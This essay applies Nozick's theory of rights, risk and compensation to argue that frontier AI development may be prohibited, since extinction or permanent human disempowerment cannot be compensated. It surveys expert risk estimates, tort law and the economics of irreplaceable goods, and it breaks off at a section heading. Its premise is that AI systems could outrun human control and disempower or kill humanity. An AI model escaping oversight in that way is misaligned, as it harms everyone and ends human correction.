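# Uncompensable catastrophic harms and the case for prohibiting risky AI development

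## The argument and the ideas it needs

Some theories of rights allow people to put others at risk without asking them, as long as they pay for any resulting damage. The best-known such theory comes from Robert Nozick (1938–2002), an American philosopher whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, limited mainly to protecting life, liberty, property and contract. His theory may support a ban on some of the most ambitious work in artificial intelligence (AI), because AI developers may be risking harms that no one could pay for.

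Suppose a factory's furnace might set fire to a neighbour's shed, and the owner has not asked the neighbour's permission to run it. The owner may run it anyway, because if the shed burns, the owner can pay the neighbour enough to leave them no worse off than if the factory had never opened. Now suppose a company is developing an AI system that might kill everyone. If it does, nobody will be left to pay or receive compensation. Does it follow that the company may not build the system, and that other people may stop it?

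### Rights, risks and compensation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick's rights are mostly claim-rights that hold before any government or contract exists. You have a claim-right to whistle if other people have an enforceable duty not to stop you, whereas a liberty-right to whistle means only that you have no duty to keep quiet. Nozick's rights are also negative, which means that they forbid people to do certain things to you but don't oblige anyone to do things for you. You can waive these rights, as a boxer does when he agrees to a match in which his opponent may punch him.

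Nozick calls an act a boundary crossing when it enters the area a person's rights protect, such as injuring them or taking their property. Burning down the shed is a boundary crossing. A risk imposition is an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The factory imposes a risk every day the furnace runs, even when nothing burns.

Consent can make it acceptable to impose a risk on people, and Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses a taxi ride to show how little consent AI developers have. The driver, impatient at a rising bridge, asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, has asked few or none of the people he would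 put at risk, though a new model might endanger all eight billion people.

Getting consent from everyone at risk is hardly practical, as Häggström concedes. If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and under any weaker rule some people bear a risk they haven't agreed to. Häggström would accept democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is central to the campaigns. This is hard to reconcile with Nozick's view that a group is no more entitled than a single person to violate someone's rights. Compensation matters so much in a theory like Nozick's because an actor can offer it when consent can't be obtained.

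Full compensation is a payment that leaves the victim no worse off, by the victim's own preferences, than if the act had never happened. It can come after the fact, to the people who suffered the harm, or in advance, to everyone exposed to the risk. A harm is uncompensable if nobody can fully compensate for it after the fact, either because no sum is enough or because no one is left to pay, receive or enforce payment. Extinction is the obvious candidate, but permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but humanity never regains control over its future, may also qualify.

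A prohibition is a rule that forbids an act and punishes it even if the actor offers compensation or no harm results. A liability rule allows the act but makes the actor pay for any harm it causes. If a factory's furnace might set fire to a shed, a liability rule lets the owner run the factory and pay if the shed burns, whereas a prohibition penalises the owner for lighting the furnace at all.

### Rights and the sum of costs and benefits

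Someone who judges actions by their total harms and benefits would treat the furnace and the AI system alike, multiplying the possible harm by its probability and comparing the result with the benefits. Häggström calculates that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. If the model's medical discoveries would save more lives than that, this reasoning supports releasing it, whether or not the people at risk agreed. Nozick objects to adding harms and benefits across people in this way. A person can sensibly endure a painful operation for the sake of their own later health, because the person who suffers also benefits, but a stranger's benefit does not compensate someone who is harmed. Nozick therefore treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. On this view, even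 very large benefits from AI do not by themselves justify risking the life of someone who has not agreed.

Nozick's argument against adding up gains and losses across people is open to dispute. He accuses his opponents of imagining a social entity that suffers and benefits as a single person does, a charge the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes as too easy. A utilitarian can reply that it is rational to keep losses low whoever bears them, and that prudence about one's own life is one instance of this. A reader who accepts this reply has no reason to accept the argument below. Such a reader may still oppose risky AI development because the expected losses are too great, but that is a different argument and is also disputed. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 deaths seriously but declines to base a moral prohibition on it alone, because theorists still disagree about multiplying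 tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

### The argument

1. A person may impose a risk of crossing someone's boundary without that person's consent only by compensating them.
2. No one can compensate people for extinction or permanent disempowerment.
3. Frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose systems, imposes a risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment.
4. That risk is too large to count among the ordinary risks that everyone may impose on everyone else.
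5. So frontier AI development is impermissible, and others may prohibit it.

Premise 1 is a moral principle that no experiment could settle. Nozick derives it from a wider rule about acts that cross other people's boundaries. Premise 2 is also philosophical, although facts are relevant to it. For example, people would still be alive after a permanent loss of control, and somebody might in principle still pay them. Premise 3 is empirical. Premise 4 combines a factual question about the size of the risk with a moral question about how much risk people may impose in daily life.

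Without premise 4, the argument would imply that every uncompensated risk of disaster is wrong, even the risk in crossing a street. Häggström points out that crossing a street carries a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war.

The argument also needs "compensate" to mean the same thing in premises 1 and 2. Extinction rules out payment afterwards, but a developer might try to pay everyone beforehand, and a defender of the argument has to show why that would fail. The conclusion makes two claims, that the development is wrong and that others may forbid it. The second does not follow from the first, because many wrongs, such as breaking a promise to visit a friend, do not permit anyone to use force. Nozick closes this gap by holding that claim-rights are enforceable, but this leaves open who may enforce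 them.

If people could receive full compensation for disempowerment, the argument could still rest on extinction alone. Only the probability of extinction would then matter, but most published estimates combine extinction with disempowerment or measure something else.

### How likely are extinction and disempowerment?

The wording closest to premise 3 comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which asked about the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a slightly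 altered version of the question, the mean was 50.5%, which illustrates how much the result depends on who chooses to attend.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the AI Impacts question. In reply to doubts about the survey's method, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that researchers answered four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes, and that the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other, so the exact phrasing matters little. This does not address the suspicion that asking about extinction at all makes it seem a real possibility.

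Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that answers a fresh set of questions every month or two. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. For the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people then alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

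| Catastrophe by | Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant | Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures fit premise 3 only loosely. They cover the death of a tenth of humanity, so the panel's estimate for extinction would be lower. They also exclude a loss of control that left people alive. The estimates in the 2050 and 2100 columns differ fivefold, so it matters which of the two scenarios is real, and people inside the industry lean towards the faster one. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

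Estimates for extinction alone are less common. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses one from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the mean forecast of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

Other recent estimates are less alarming or less reliable than they look. In the study reported by Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 at least 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, and premise 3 concerns something much worse. Kauk (2026), in *Large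 language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. However, language models learn from human writing, so their agreement probably reflects what people have published more than any independent insight.

Experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from very low to near certainty. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm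 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer to extinction and others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

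Many researchers have other worries. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 of them. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question about what worried respondents most, and concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the existential threat was not what troubled them. This is real evidence that alarm is not the default among AI researchers, but it is weak evidence against premise 3, because a researcher can worry most about disinformation and still put the probability of extinction at 5%. The fieldwork also dates from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models, and opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems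 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that many skilled machine-learning experts know little about the central ideas in AI safety, and attributes part of the disagreement to this unfamiliarity. A sceptic can reply that the fear may come first, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study the reasons for fearing it.

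A deeper complaint is that nobody has data from which to calculate such a probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure like Hubinger's 10% gives a claim unearned scientific authority. Hinton more or less agrees, and calls all such estimates wild guesses. The complaint is fair, but it counts against LeCun's confidence as much as Yampolskiy's, and it does not make the risk zero. Häggström, who puts the current risk well into double digits, thinks that because reliable estimates are lacking, developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

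The argument does not need a precise figure, because premise 3 requires only that the risk be real. Most of the surveys and forecasts estimate it at a few percent or more over the century, though some serious people think it is far higher or far lower. If we accept premise 3 on that basis, the remaining dispute is about the moral premises. The first question is why an offer to pay should ever make it permissible to endanger someone who has not agreed.

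## Nozick's rule for acts that cross other people's boundaries

Nozick takes up this question in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he imagines people living without a government. Most pay a private agency to protect their rights, but a few insist on catching and punishing wrongdoers themselves, by methods that might punish the innocent. To decide whether the agency may stop them, Nozick needs a general account of when one person may prevent another from doing something that is only risky. Premise 1, under which people may impose risks without consent only if they compensate, comes from the rule he develops as part of that account.

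### Two questions

Nozick holds that consent makes it permissible to cross a person's boundaries, and that people may consent to anything unless they owe it to a third party not to. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher on whose ideas Nozick builds, made an exception for killing, because he thought people had no right to kill themselves and so could not give anyone else permission to kill them.

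Nozick asks two questions about the difficult cases, which are crossings without consent. Why should a society prohibit any act if the person who does it compensates the victims? And why not instead prohibit every crossing the victim has not agreed to beforehand?

One reason for penalties on top of compensation is that some people escape without paying. Suppose a thief stands to gain $1,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. On average the theft is profitable unless getting caught costs more than $9,000. Compensation and trial costs may well come to less than that, so making thieves pay only these amounts would deter few of them. This argument applies to people who hide or refuse to pay, and Nozick then asks whether there is also a reason to prohibit boundary crossings by people who pay in full.

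### Full compensation and market compensation

Full compensation for the burnt shed would leave the factory's neighbour no worse off than if there had been no fire. Nozick assumes that victims take reasonable precautions, so if the neighbour leaves tools in a shed that is already smouldering, the factory's owner need not pay for them. Nozick acknowledges that he ignores some difficult cases, such as a victim whose position was getting worse anyway.

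Full compensation can still be unfair. Suppose the owner would pay up to $10,000 for permission to burn down the shed, and the neighbour would accept anything from $4,000 upwards. A deal at any price in between would benefit both. If the owner may burn the shed first and pay full compensation later, the neighbour gets $4,000, which only just makes up for the loss, and the owner keeps the entire $6,000 gain. Market compensation is the price they would have reached by bargaining, which would usually be higher. Nozick knows of no theory for determining the fair price within the range. He thinks the best way to discover it is to let them bargain, which means stopping the owner from acting until the neighbour agrees.

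Nozick thinks people deserve the market price, rather than the lower rate of bare full compensation, for side effects such as smoke as well as for the use of their property, because a place to dump smoke is itself something that people can buy and sell. AI developers therefore could not claim the lower rate by arguing that any harm they caused would be a by-product of their work.

However, unfair prices are a weak reason for prohibition. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, points out that the actor could pay more than the minimum.

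### The argument from fear

Nozick's longest argument for prohibition concerns fear. He imagines someone hearing that a man slipped outside a house, broke his arm and collected $2,000 by suing. The listener may think the man was lucky. But if a stranger then warned that the listener's own arm might be broken in the next month, and that $2,000 would follow if it was, the listener would spend the month jumping at noises. Even an extra $500 would not remove the fear. A warning that someone might take the listener's car, and pay in full for the inconvenience, would cause no such fear.

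If the law allowed assaults as long as attackers compensated their victims, many people who were never attacked would live in fear, and no particular attacker would owe them anything for it. Nozick concludes that the public, not just the victim, has a legitimate interest in prohibiting assault. Keeping the attacks secret would not help, because people would still know that the system allowed them. Requiring attackers to announce their plans and pay everyone they frightened would not help much either, because almost nobody could afford to, and people would worry about announcements they had missed.

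Even if AI development frightened most of the public in this way, fear alone would be a poor reason to ban it. Nozick says that an act must cross a boundary before the question of prohibiting it arises, and that making other people unhappy is not enough. He later suggests that imposing a risk might cross a boundary because of the fear it causes, but Sobel argues that a libertarian cannot consistently treat fear this way. Libertarians think that nobody has an enforceable duty to rescue strangers. People may reasonably fear being left to die at the bottom of a well, yet libertarians do not conclude that passers-by must help them or compensate them for the fear.

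A rule based on fear also has no obvious limit. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes the economist and anarchist Murray Rothbard, who warned in 1977 that if people may use force against whatever risks they fear, the same reasoning will justify any tyranny. Warren largely agrees, and would allow force only against aggressive acts. A robber trying to enter a house is committing one, but known robbers who meet for pizza are not, even if their meeting makes a robbery more likely. Yet Warren admits that this proposal would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Rothbard's warning is a good reason not to rely on fear, but Warren's alternative does not clearly cover AI development, which is more like a dangerous experiment than a burglary.

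People's fears are an unreliable guide to danger. Nozick wonders whether people who grew up amid random assaults would learn to tolerate them, in which case they would be less afraid even though they were injured just as often. People might likewise get used to living with dangerous AI systems without becoming any safer, and those who had never heard of the danger would not fear it.

Nozick also designed his argument for fear that persists even when people know they will be fully compensated. Nobody could compensate people for extinction from AI, and this is a better reason for a ban than their fear of it.

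### Why Nozick permits some crossings

Nozick has other objections to letting people cross boundaries and pay compensation afterwards. Such a system uses people as means and leaves them knowing that others may upset their plans at any moment. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate. Even when compensation is possible, the actor may be unable to afford it, and Nozick asks whether insurance could cover the shortfall.

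Despite these objections, Nozick argues against prohibiting every crossing without consent. Such a ban would punish people for accidents, so even people with good intentions could not feel secure. People who know that an act may cross a boundary sometimes cannot get consent, because they don't know who will be hurt or can't reach that person in time. In other cases consent is possible but prohibitively expensive to get, as when the person is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence, or when only a survey of the whole population would identify the future victim. A ban would also prevent acts that do more than enough good to pay for the compensation.

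Nozick thinks that efficiency cannot justify crossing people's boundaries for marginal benefits, so he rejects the efficient rule of allowing a crossing whenever asking first would cost more than compensating later. Requiring the benefits to be "great enough" is not much help either unless a society has some way to decide what is great enough. He gives no exact principle in this part of the chapter, but he sets two necessary conditions. People may do something without consent and pay compensation afterwards only if consent is impossible or very costly to obtain and the act does not cause general fear.

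Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, blames Nozick's difficulties on treating each risky act as an isolated event in which one person creates a risk and another bears it, when in ordinary life everyone does both. Rabinowitz prefers public rules about who may take which risks, made by people chosen through democratic procedures. This argument is persuasive for driving, since most people whom drivers endanger also drive or ride in cars. It is a weaker criticism of how Nozick would treat frontier AI, because a few companies create the risk and almost everyone else only bears it.

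AI developers seem to meet the condition about consent, because nobody can negotiate with eight billion people individually. But meeting it would only let them act without asking first, and they would still have to compensate the people affected. Nozick also says that the obstacle to consent must be something other than the victim's refusal, so once people have said no, a developer cannot argue that asking them would have been impractical.

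### Injuries that no one can compensate

Nozick deals with uncompensable injuries briefly, on pages 65 and 66. If such injuries exist, he writes, they would not fall under a policy of allowing acts as long as the actor compensates the victim. Strictly speaking, the policy would allow them on that condition, but since nobody could meet it, "in effect they would be unallowed". This follows from the ordinary requirement to compensate, so Nozick does not need a special rule about terrible harms.

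Within Nozick's framework, it is hard to avoid forbidding boundary crossings that cannot be compensated. Sobel thinks that Nozick's main arguments for limiting crossing and paying all fail, and that Nozick should either have allowed it everywhere or given it up. But even if he had allowed it everywhere, Sobel notes, crossings that require impossible levels of compensation would still be forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same conclusion in legal terms, saying that a right that normally guarantees only compensation becomes equivalent to a veto when compensation is impossible, as with killing, maiming and lifelong enslavement. The neighbour in the bargaining example had a lowest price of $4,000, but if no sum would make up for an injury, there is no lowest price, and only the victim's free consent could make the act permissible.

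Nozick claims less than this. His sentence begins with "if", and he immediately sets the "difficult issue" aside to discuss fear. A few pages later he says only that some injuries may not be compensable. He gives no examples in either place, and he is not thinking about the death of everyone. The passage therefore supports premise 1, but anyone who uses it against AI developers must establish premise 2 separately.

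It also concerns injuries, whereas premise 1 concerns risks. Killing everyone would cross boundaries on any account, but a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone will probably kill nobody. So we need to know how Nozick's theory treats acts that only might cross a boundary.

### Three ways to treat a risky act

On pages 75 and 76 Nozick lists the possibilities for any act that risks crossing someone's boundary:

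1. Prohibit the act and punish anyone who does it, even if they pay compensation or no crossing results.
2. Permit the act if the actor compensates the people whose boundaries it actually crosses.
3. Permit the act if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not it crosses their boundaries.

Under the third option, the factory's owner would pay all the neighbours for living beside a furnace, even if no shed ever burned. Nozick does not choose one of the three options for every case, and he cannot find a principled line between the risks that violate rights and those that do not. Paying only the people who suffer harm is far cheaper, he notes. Paying everyone exposed makes more sense if imposing a risk is itself a boundary crossing. People could also convert either payment scheme into the other. Neighbours could pool their payments into a fund for whoever's shed burns,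 and people could sell in advance the right to a payment on their death.

Requiring compensation after the fact is strange when the harm is extinction. Taken literally, the condition would allow a company to build a dangerous system and wait to see whether it caused harm. The company would owe nothing and would have done nothing wrong if the system proved harmless. If it killed everyone, the company would have broken the rule, but nobody would be alive to enforce it.

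Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, explains the problem with judging conduct by its results. She argues that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the outcome. People have to decide what to do before they know the results, so a rule that depends on the results cannot guide them. The law often restricts risky conduct whether or not it causes harm. Drunk drivers face punishment even if they get home safely, and American companies may not sell a new drug until the regulator has approved it.

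A more sensible version of Nozick's rule would test in advance whether the actor could pay for the harm that might follow. A company that risks extinction would fail this test. Nozick sees the appeal of such a test, and asks how anyone can be allowed to impose risks on people they could not compensate. But he also thinks a society that banned every such risk would hardly be free. This worry leads him to the Principle of Compensation, which concerns people who lose out when others ban their risky activities.

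Fried's criticism also creates a problem for premise 1. She argues that whether to allow an act and who should bear the cost of any harm are separate questions, and she calls Nozick's treatment of them "a particularly spectacular train wreck". A government could allow a useful vaccine and pay the few people it injures out of taxes, or ban a reckless stunt even if the performer could easily pay for the damage. If she is right, premise 1 needs a further reason why a developer's inability to pay should settle whether AI development may go ahead.

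Nozick's answer depends on his view of rights. He thinks that nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others, and full compensation ensures that the person whose boundary is crossed does not end up worse off. This gives anyone who shares his view a reason to make permission depend on compensation, but others need a different standard for acceptable risks. Fried thinks the only one currently available is some form of cost-benefit analysis.

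A strict demand for compensation after the fact would also forbid too much. Sobel considers pollution that gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Each person might accept a payment for this risk, but on average the pollution will kill one of them, and probably no payment could compensate that person for dying. If the polluter must fully compensate the dead, ordinary industry is as impermissible as frontier AI. To avoid this result, a defender of the argument has to exempt ordinary risks, as premise 4 does, or allow those who impose some deadly risks to compensate people in advance. Nozick suggests that paying everyone exposed might be the next best thing if death cannot be compensated, and an AI developer could try to appeal to this suggestion.

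### Does crossing and paying fit with self-ownership?

Sobel's larger objection is that Nozick's rule conflicts with self-ownership, the idea that people own their bodies and so have very strong rights over them. Strict self-ownership would make normal life impossible. Sobel imagines a pollutant from cars, planes and toaster factories whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If people own their skin, nobody may make it itch without permission, and much of the world's economy would have to shut down. Nozick avoids this by letting people "cross and compensate", as Sobel puts it. Sobel sees advantages in this, since small harms become easy to put right and nobody has to end up worse off for the sake of others.

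Owners normally decide what happens to their property, and in chapter 7 Nozick calls this right to decide the core of ownership. If other people may use someone's body without consent and then pay, they are in effect its part-owners. Nozick objects to redistributive theories of justice because they make people part-owners of others in this way. He also bases rights on people's ability to plan their own lives, yet his rule would let strangers interrupt those plans if they paid compensation.

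The rule also doesn't solve the problem of pollution. Sobel describes a rich man, modelled on the businessman Howard Hughes, who is so fussy about contaminants that he won't accept any payment for breathing slightly dirtier air. Because Nozick measures compensation by the victim's own preferences, one such person could stop everyone else from driving.

A defender of Nozick can reply that he never adopts the general rule Sobel attributes to him. On this reading, the conflicts Sobel finds are Nozick's own reasons for being wary of the rule, since he complains that it lets people be used as means and exposes their plans to arbitrary interference. Sobel doubts that crossing a person's boundary and paying compensation uses that person in any objectionable way if it leaves them no worse off. The defender can answer that using people without their consent is wrong even if they lose nothing by it,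 and that Nozick turns to the much narrower Principle of Compensation hoping to avoid this wrong.

The reply is right about Nozick's misgivings, but it does not show that he gives up the rule. He never explicitly rejects it, and he later says that airlines and airports should compensate people whose homes lose value because of aircraft noise, without suggesting that each household has a veto. He seems to permit crossing a boundary and paying compensation, within limits he does not manage to state exactly. The contradiction may also be less direct than Sobel suggests, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick does not mention self-ownership in the part of the book that contains chapter 4. The encyclopedia still finds a similar tension, because in chapter 7 Nozick objects to seizing the fruits of people's labour without their consent and gives no hint that compensation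 would make it acceptable.

Both readings of Nozick forbid uncompensable crossings without consent, so the argument about AI holds on either one. If he rejected crossing a boundary and then paying for it, developers would need everyone's consent and could not substitute money. Some libertarians already take this stricter view. Warren quotes Randy Barnett, who holds that compensation never makes aggression permissible, although an agreed price does make an exchange permissible. The stricter view would strengthen premise 1, but it would also make furnaces and toasters much harder to justify.

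Sobel's proposed solution is a greater threat to premise 1. Sobel thinks believers in self-ownership should require less social benefit to justify less serious infringements. Driving and using toasters would then be permissible again. A risk of extinction would still need an enormous justification, but a developer could try to provide one by citing cures for diseases and other benefits to humanity. Nozick's rights were supposed to rule out that kind of reasoning.

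## What makes a harm uncompensable: death and extinction

Premise 2, that no one can compensate people for extinction, seems obvious but needs its own defence, because Nozick never says which injuries are beyond compensation. Compensation can fail for several unrelated reasons, and some of them apply to a single road death as much as to extinction.

### Five ways for compensation to fail

Some harms can't be compensated because the victim would rather have avoided the injury than receive any amount of money. Sometimes the victim no longer exists to receive a payment. The person who owes the money may be dead or bankrupt, or there may be no court to make them pay. Sometimes nobody can measure the loss, so nobody can tell whether a payment covers it.

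These failures can occur separately. A bankrupt arsonist cannot pay for the shed he burned down, even if everyone knows what it was worth. The table shows how far each failure applies to five harms.

| Harm | No sum is enough | Victim is gone | Payer is gone or bankrupt | No court is left | Loss can't be measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost heirloom | Rarely | No | Sometimes | No | Partly |
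| Lost limb | For some people | No | Sometimes | No | Partly |
| One death | For most people | Yes | Sometimes | No | Largely |
| City destroyed | For most of the dead | Yes, for the dead | Probably | No | Largely |
| Human extinction | For nearly everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the neighbour's shed contained a portrait of his or her great-grandmother, the neighbour might call it priceless but would probably accept a million dollars for it. If a city were destroyed, courts elsewhere could still hear the survivors' claims, though few companies could afford to pay them. Even after a minor injury, there may be nobody to pay. In a chapter of *Compensatory Justice* (1991), edited by Chapman, Ellen Frankel Paul gives the example of an injurer who dies and leaves no estate. The victim still has a right to compensation in theory, but nobody can enforce it.

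### Replacing what people lost or offering something else

Money can help a victim even when nothing can replace what they lost. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people new means to the ends they already had, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation helps people pursue different ends and leaves them as well off overall, such as a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved.

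Most public compensation schemes try to replace the means people have lost. Goodin cites an Oxford survey of eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain in the late 1970s, of which only four or five paid anything for suffering or lost faculties. Governments give blind people talking books and audible street crossings, but they do not let a blind man marry a second wife, even if that would make him as happy as he was before he lost his sight.

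Goodin thinks ends-displacing compensation cannot make it legitimate to impose a loss that would otherwise be wrong. Forcing someone to trade one set of goals for another disrupts the unity of their life and overrides their choice of what to pursue. If a stranger sold your house without asking you, you could still complain even if they got an excellent price that you would have accepted.

When the Roskill Commission asked residents what price would compensate them for losing their homes to a third London airport, 8% said they would not move at any price. Goodin suspects that £5 million would have left them better off in some sense, but thinks they had a point, because money could not replace the friends they would leave behind.

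If premise 1 required means-replacing compensation, it would forbid far too much. A factory could have to close because it endangered one portrait in a neighbour's shed. Nozick's standard is easier to meet because it requires only that victims end up no worse off, which a good enough cruise might achieve. The dead cannot be compensated even by that standard, so a defender of premise 2 does not need Goodin's stricter one.

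Goodin's claim is also weaker than premise 1. He thinks building the airport might still be right on balance, and says only that the government could not justify it by pointing to the compensation. Someone who agrees with him could accept that extinction is uncompensable and still ask whether something else justifies the risk.

### Why a finite loss may have no price

Philosophers who think some losses cannot be compensated, including Nozick on Goodin's reading, have often called those losses infinite. Goodin finds this implausible because, if losing one's life were an infinite loss, no pleasure could justify even a slight risk of death, such as the risk of driving to a restaurant.

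An economic theory avoids this difficulty. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, call a good irreplaceable if its owner thinks that the market offers nothing equivalent, or nothing that the owner would actually buy to replace it. Family snapshots, good health and the life of a child are examples. They compare how well off a person with wealth *W* is with the good, *U*<sub>with</sub>(*W*), and without it, *U*<sub>without</sub>(*W*). This gives two measures of what the good is worth:

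- The compensation *C* is the smallest payment that would make up for losing the good: *U*<sub>without</sub>(*W* + *C*) = *U*<sub>with</sub>(*W*).
- The ransom *R* is the most the person would pay to keep it: *U*<sub>without</sub>(*W*) = *U*<sub>with</sub>(*W* − *R*).

People cannot pay a ransom greater than their wealth, but compensation has no such limit. If no payment is large enough to satisfy the first equation, Cook and Graham treat *C* as infinite.

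A harm can be uncompensable even if the loss is finite. Suppose that after an injury, money can improve a person's life only up to a certain point. If that point is below how well off they were before, no payment can make up the difference. The same person might still accept a modest payment for a tiny risk of the injury. Similarly, someone can consistently believe that no amount of money could make up for their death and still accept the small risk of a fatal crash when driving to a restaurant.

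The theory also explains why people often buy little insurance for the things they value most. At a fair price, a sensible person buys insurance until an extra dollar would be worth as much to them after the loss as without it. A family whose house burns down needs money to rebuild, but a family whose child dies may value extra money no more than before, apart from funeral costs, because it can't bring the child back. Cook and Graham conclude that a household would insure each member for that person's net financial contribution plus funeral expenses. For a dependent child, the theory predicts that this amount would be negative, meaning the household would rather have more money if the child lives and less if the child dies.

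Goodin describes the theft of a Constable painting worth £100,000, which was insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that the owners had never intended to sell the painting and could never replace it, so there was no point in insuring it for its full value. Goodin also borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. This implies that she values a healthy breast at $100,000. Yet she might reasonably insure herself only for her medical expenses, because money would not restore the breast.

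People who buy little life insurance may therefore still want a lot of protection from death. An AI company could not cite the small size of most life insurance policies as evidence that people place a low value on their lives.

### What courts award when someone dies

Tort law lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them, and its damages are meant to put victims in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Keating argues in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* that money often cannot do this after a serious injury. A new walking stick fully replaces a broken one, but an artificial leg does not fully replace a lost leg.

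When a victim dies, most courts do not attempt full compensation. Under the original common law rule, which dates from medieval England, the right to sue died with either party. Legislatures have since created two kinds of claim. A survival statute lets the victim's estate pursue any claim the victim had at death, including one for pain suffered before dying. A wrongful death statute gives near relatives a claim of their own. The British Parliament passed the first wrongful death statute, Lord Campbell's Act, in 1846, and American states later copied it with variations. It covered the money that dependants would probably have received from the person killed. Leslie Kendrick, reviewing Keating's article for the online law journal Jotwell, notes that relatives may now recover for their own emotional harm too.

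Neither claim covers the value of the life to the person who died, and the vast majority of American jurisdictions award nothing for that loss. A Washington State court reasoned that damages for lost enjoyment of life are available only if the victim experienced the loss while alive.

As a result, it can be cheaper to kill people than to maim them. Jury verdicts for wrongful death in New York City averaged just over $1 million between 1984 and 1993, while verdicts in the injury cases Keating compares them with averaged over $3 million. Goodin describes awards for lost enjoyment to people with brain damage so severe that they are unaware of their loss. He explains these awards as a deterrent that keeps injurers from saving money by doing more damage.

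Keating thinks the courts are consistent in leaving out the value of the victim's life, because damages are meant to repair losses and no payment can repair this one. But leaving it out means that the threat of damages protects people least against the injuries they fear most. Punitive damages cannot solve this problem, because courts reserve them mainly for serious wrongdoing, and ordinary carelessness can also kill, as when a driver looks away for a second.

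Keating proposes that regulators set strict standards of precaution in advance. He would not ban driving or mining merely because they sometimes kill people, since he thinks they are normally to everyone's advantage. His account therefore supports premise 2 but does not lead directly to a prohibition. Someone who wants to ban frontier AI on similar grounds has to show that it differs from driving, either because it does not benefit the people it endangers or because no precaution would make it safe enough.

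### What extinction adds to eight billion deaths

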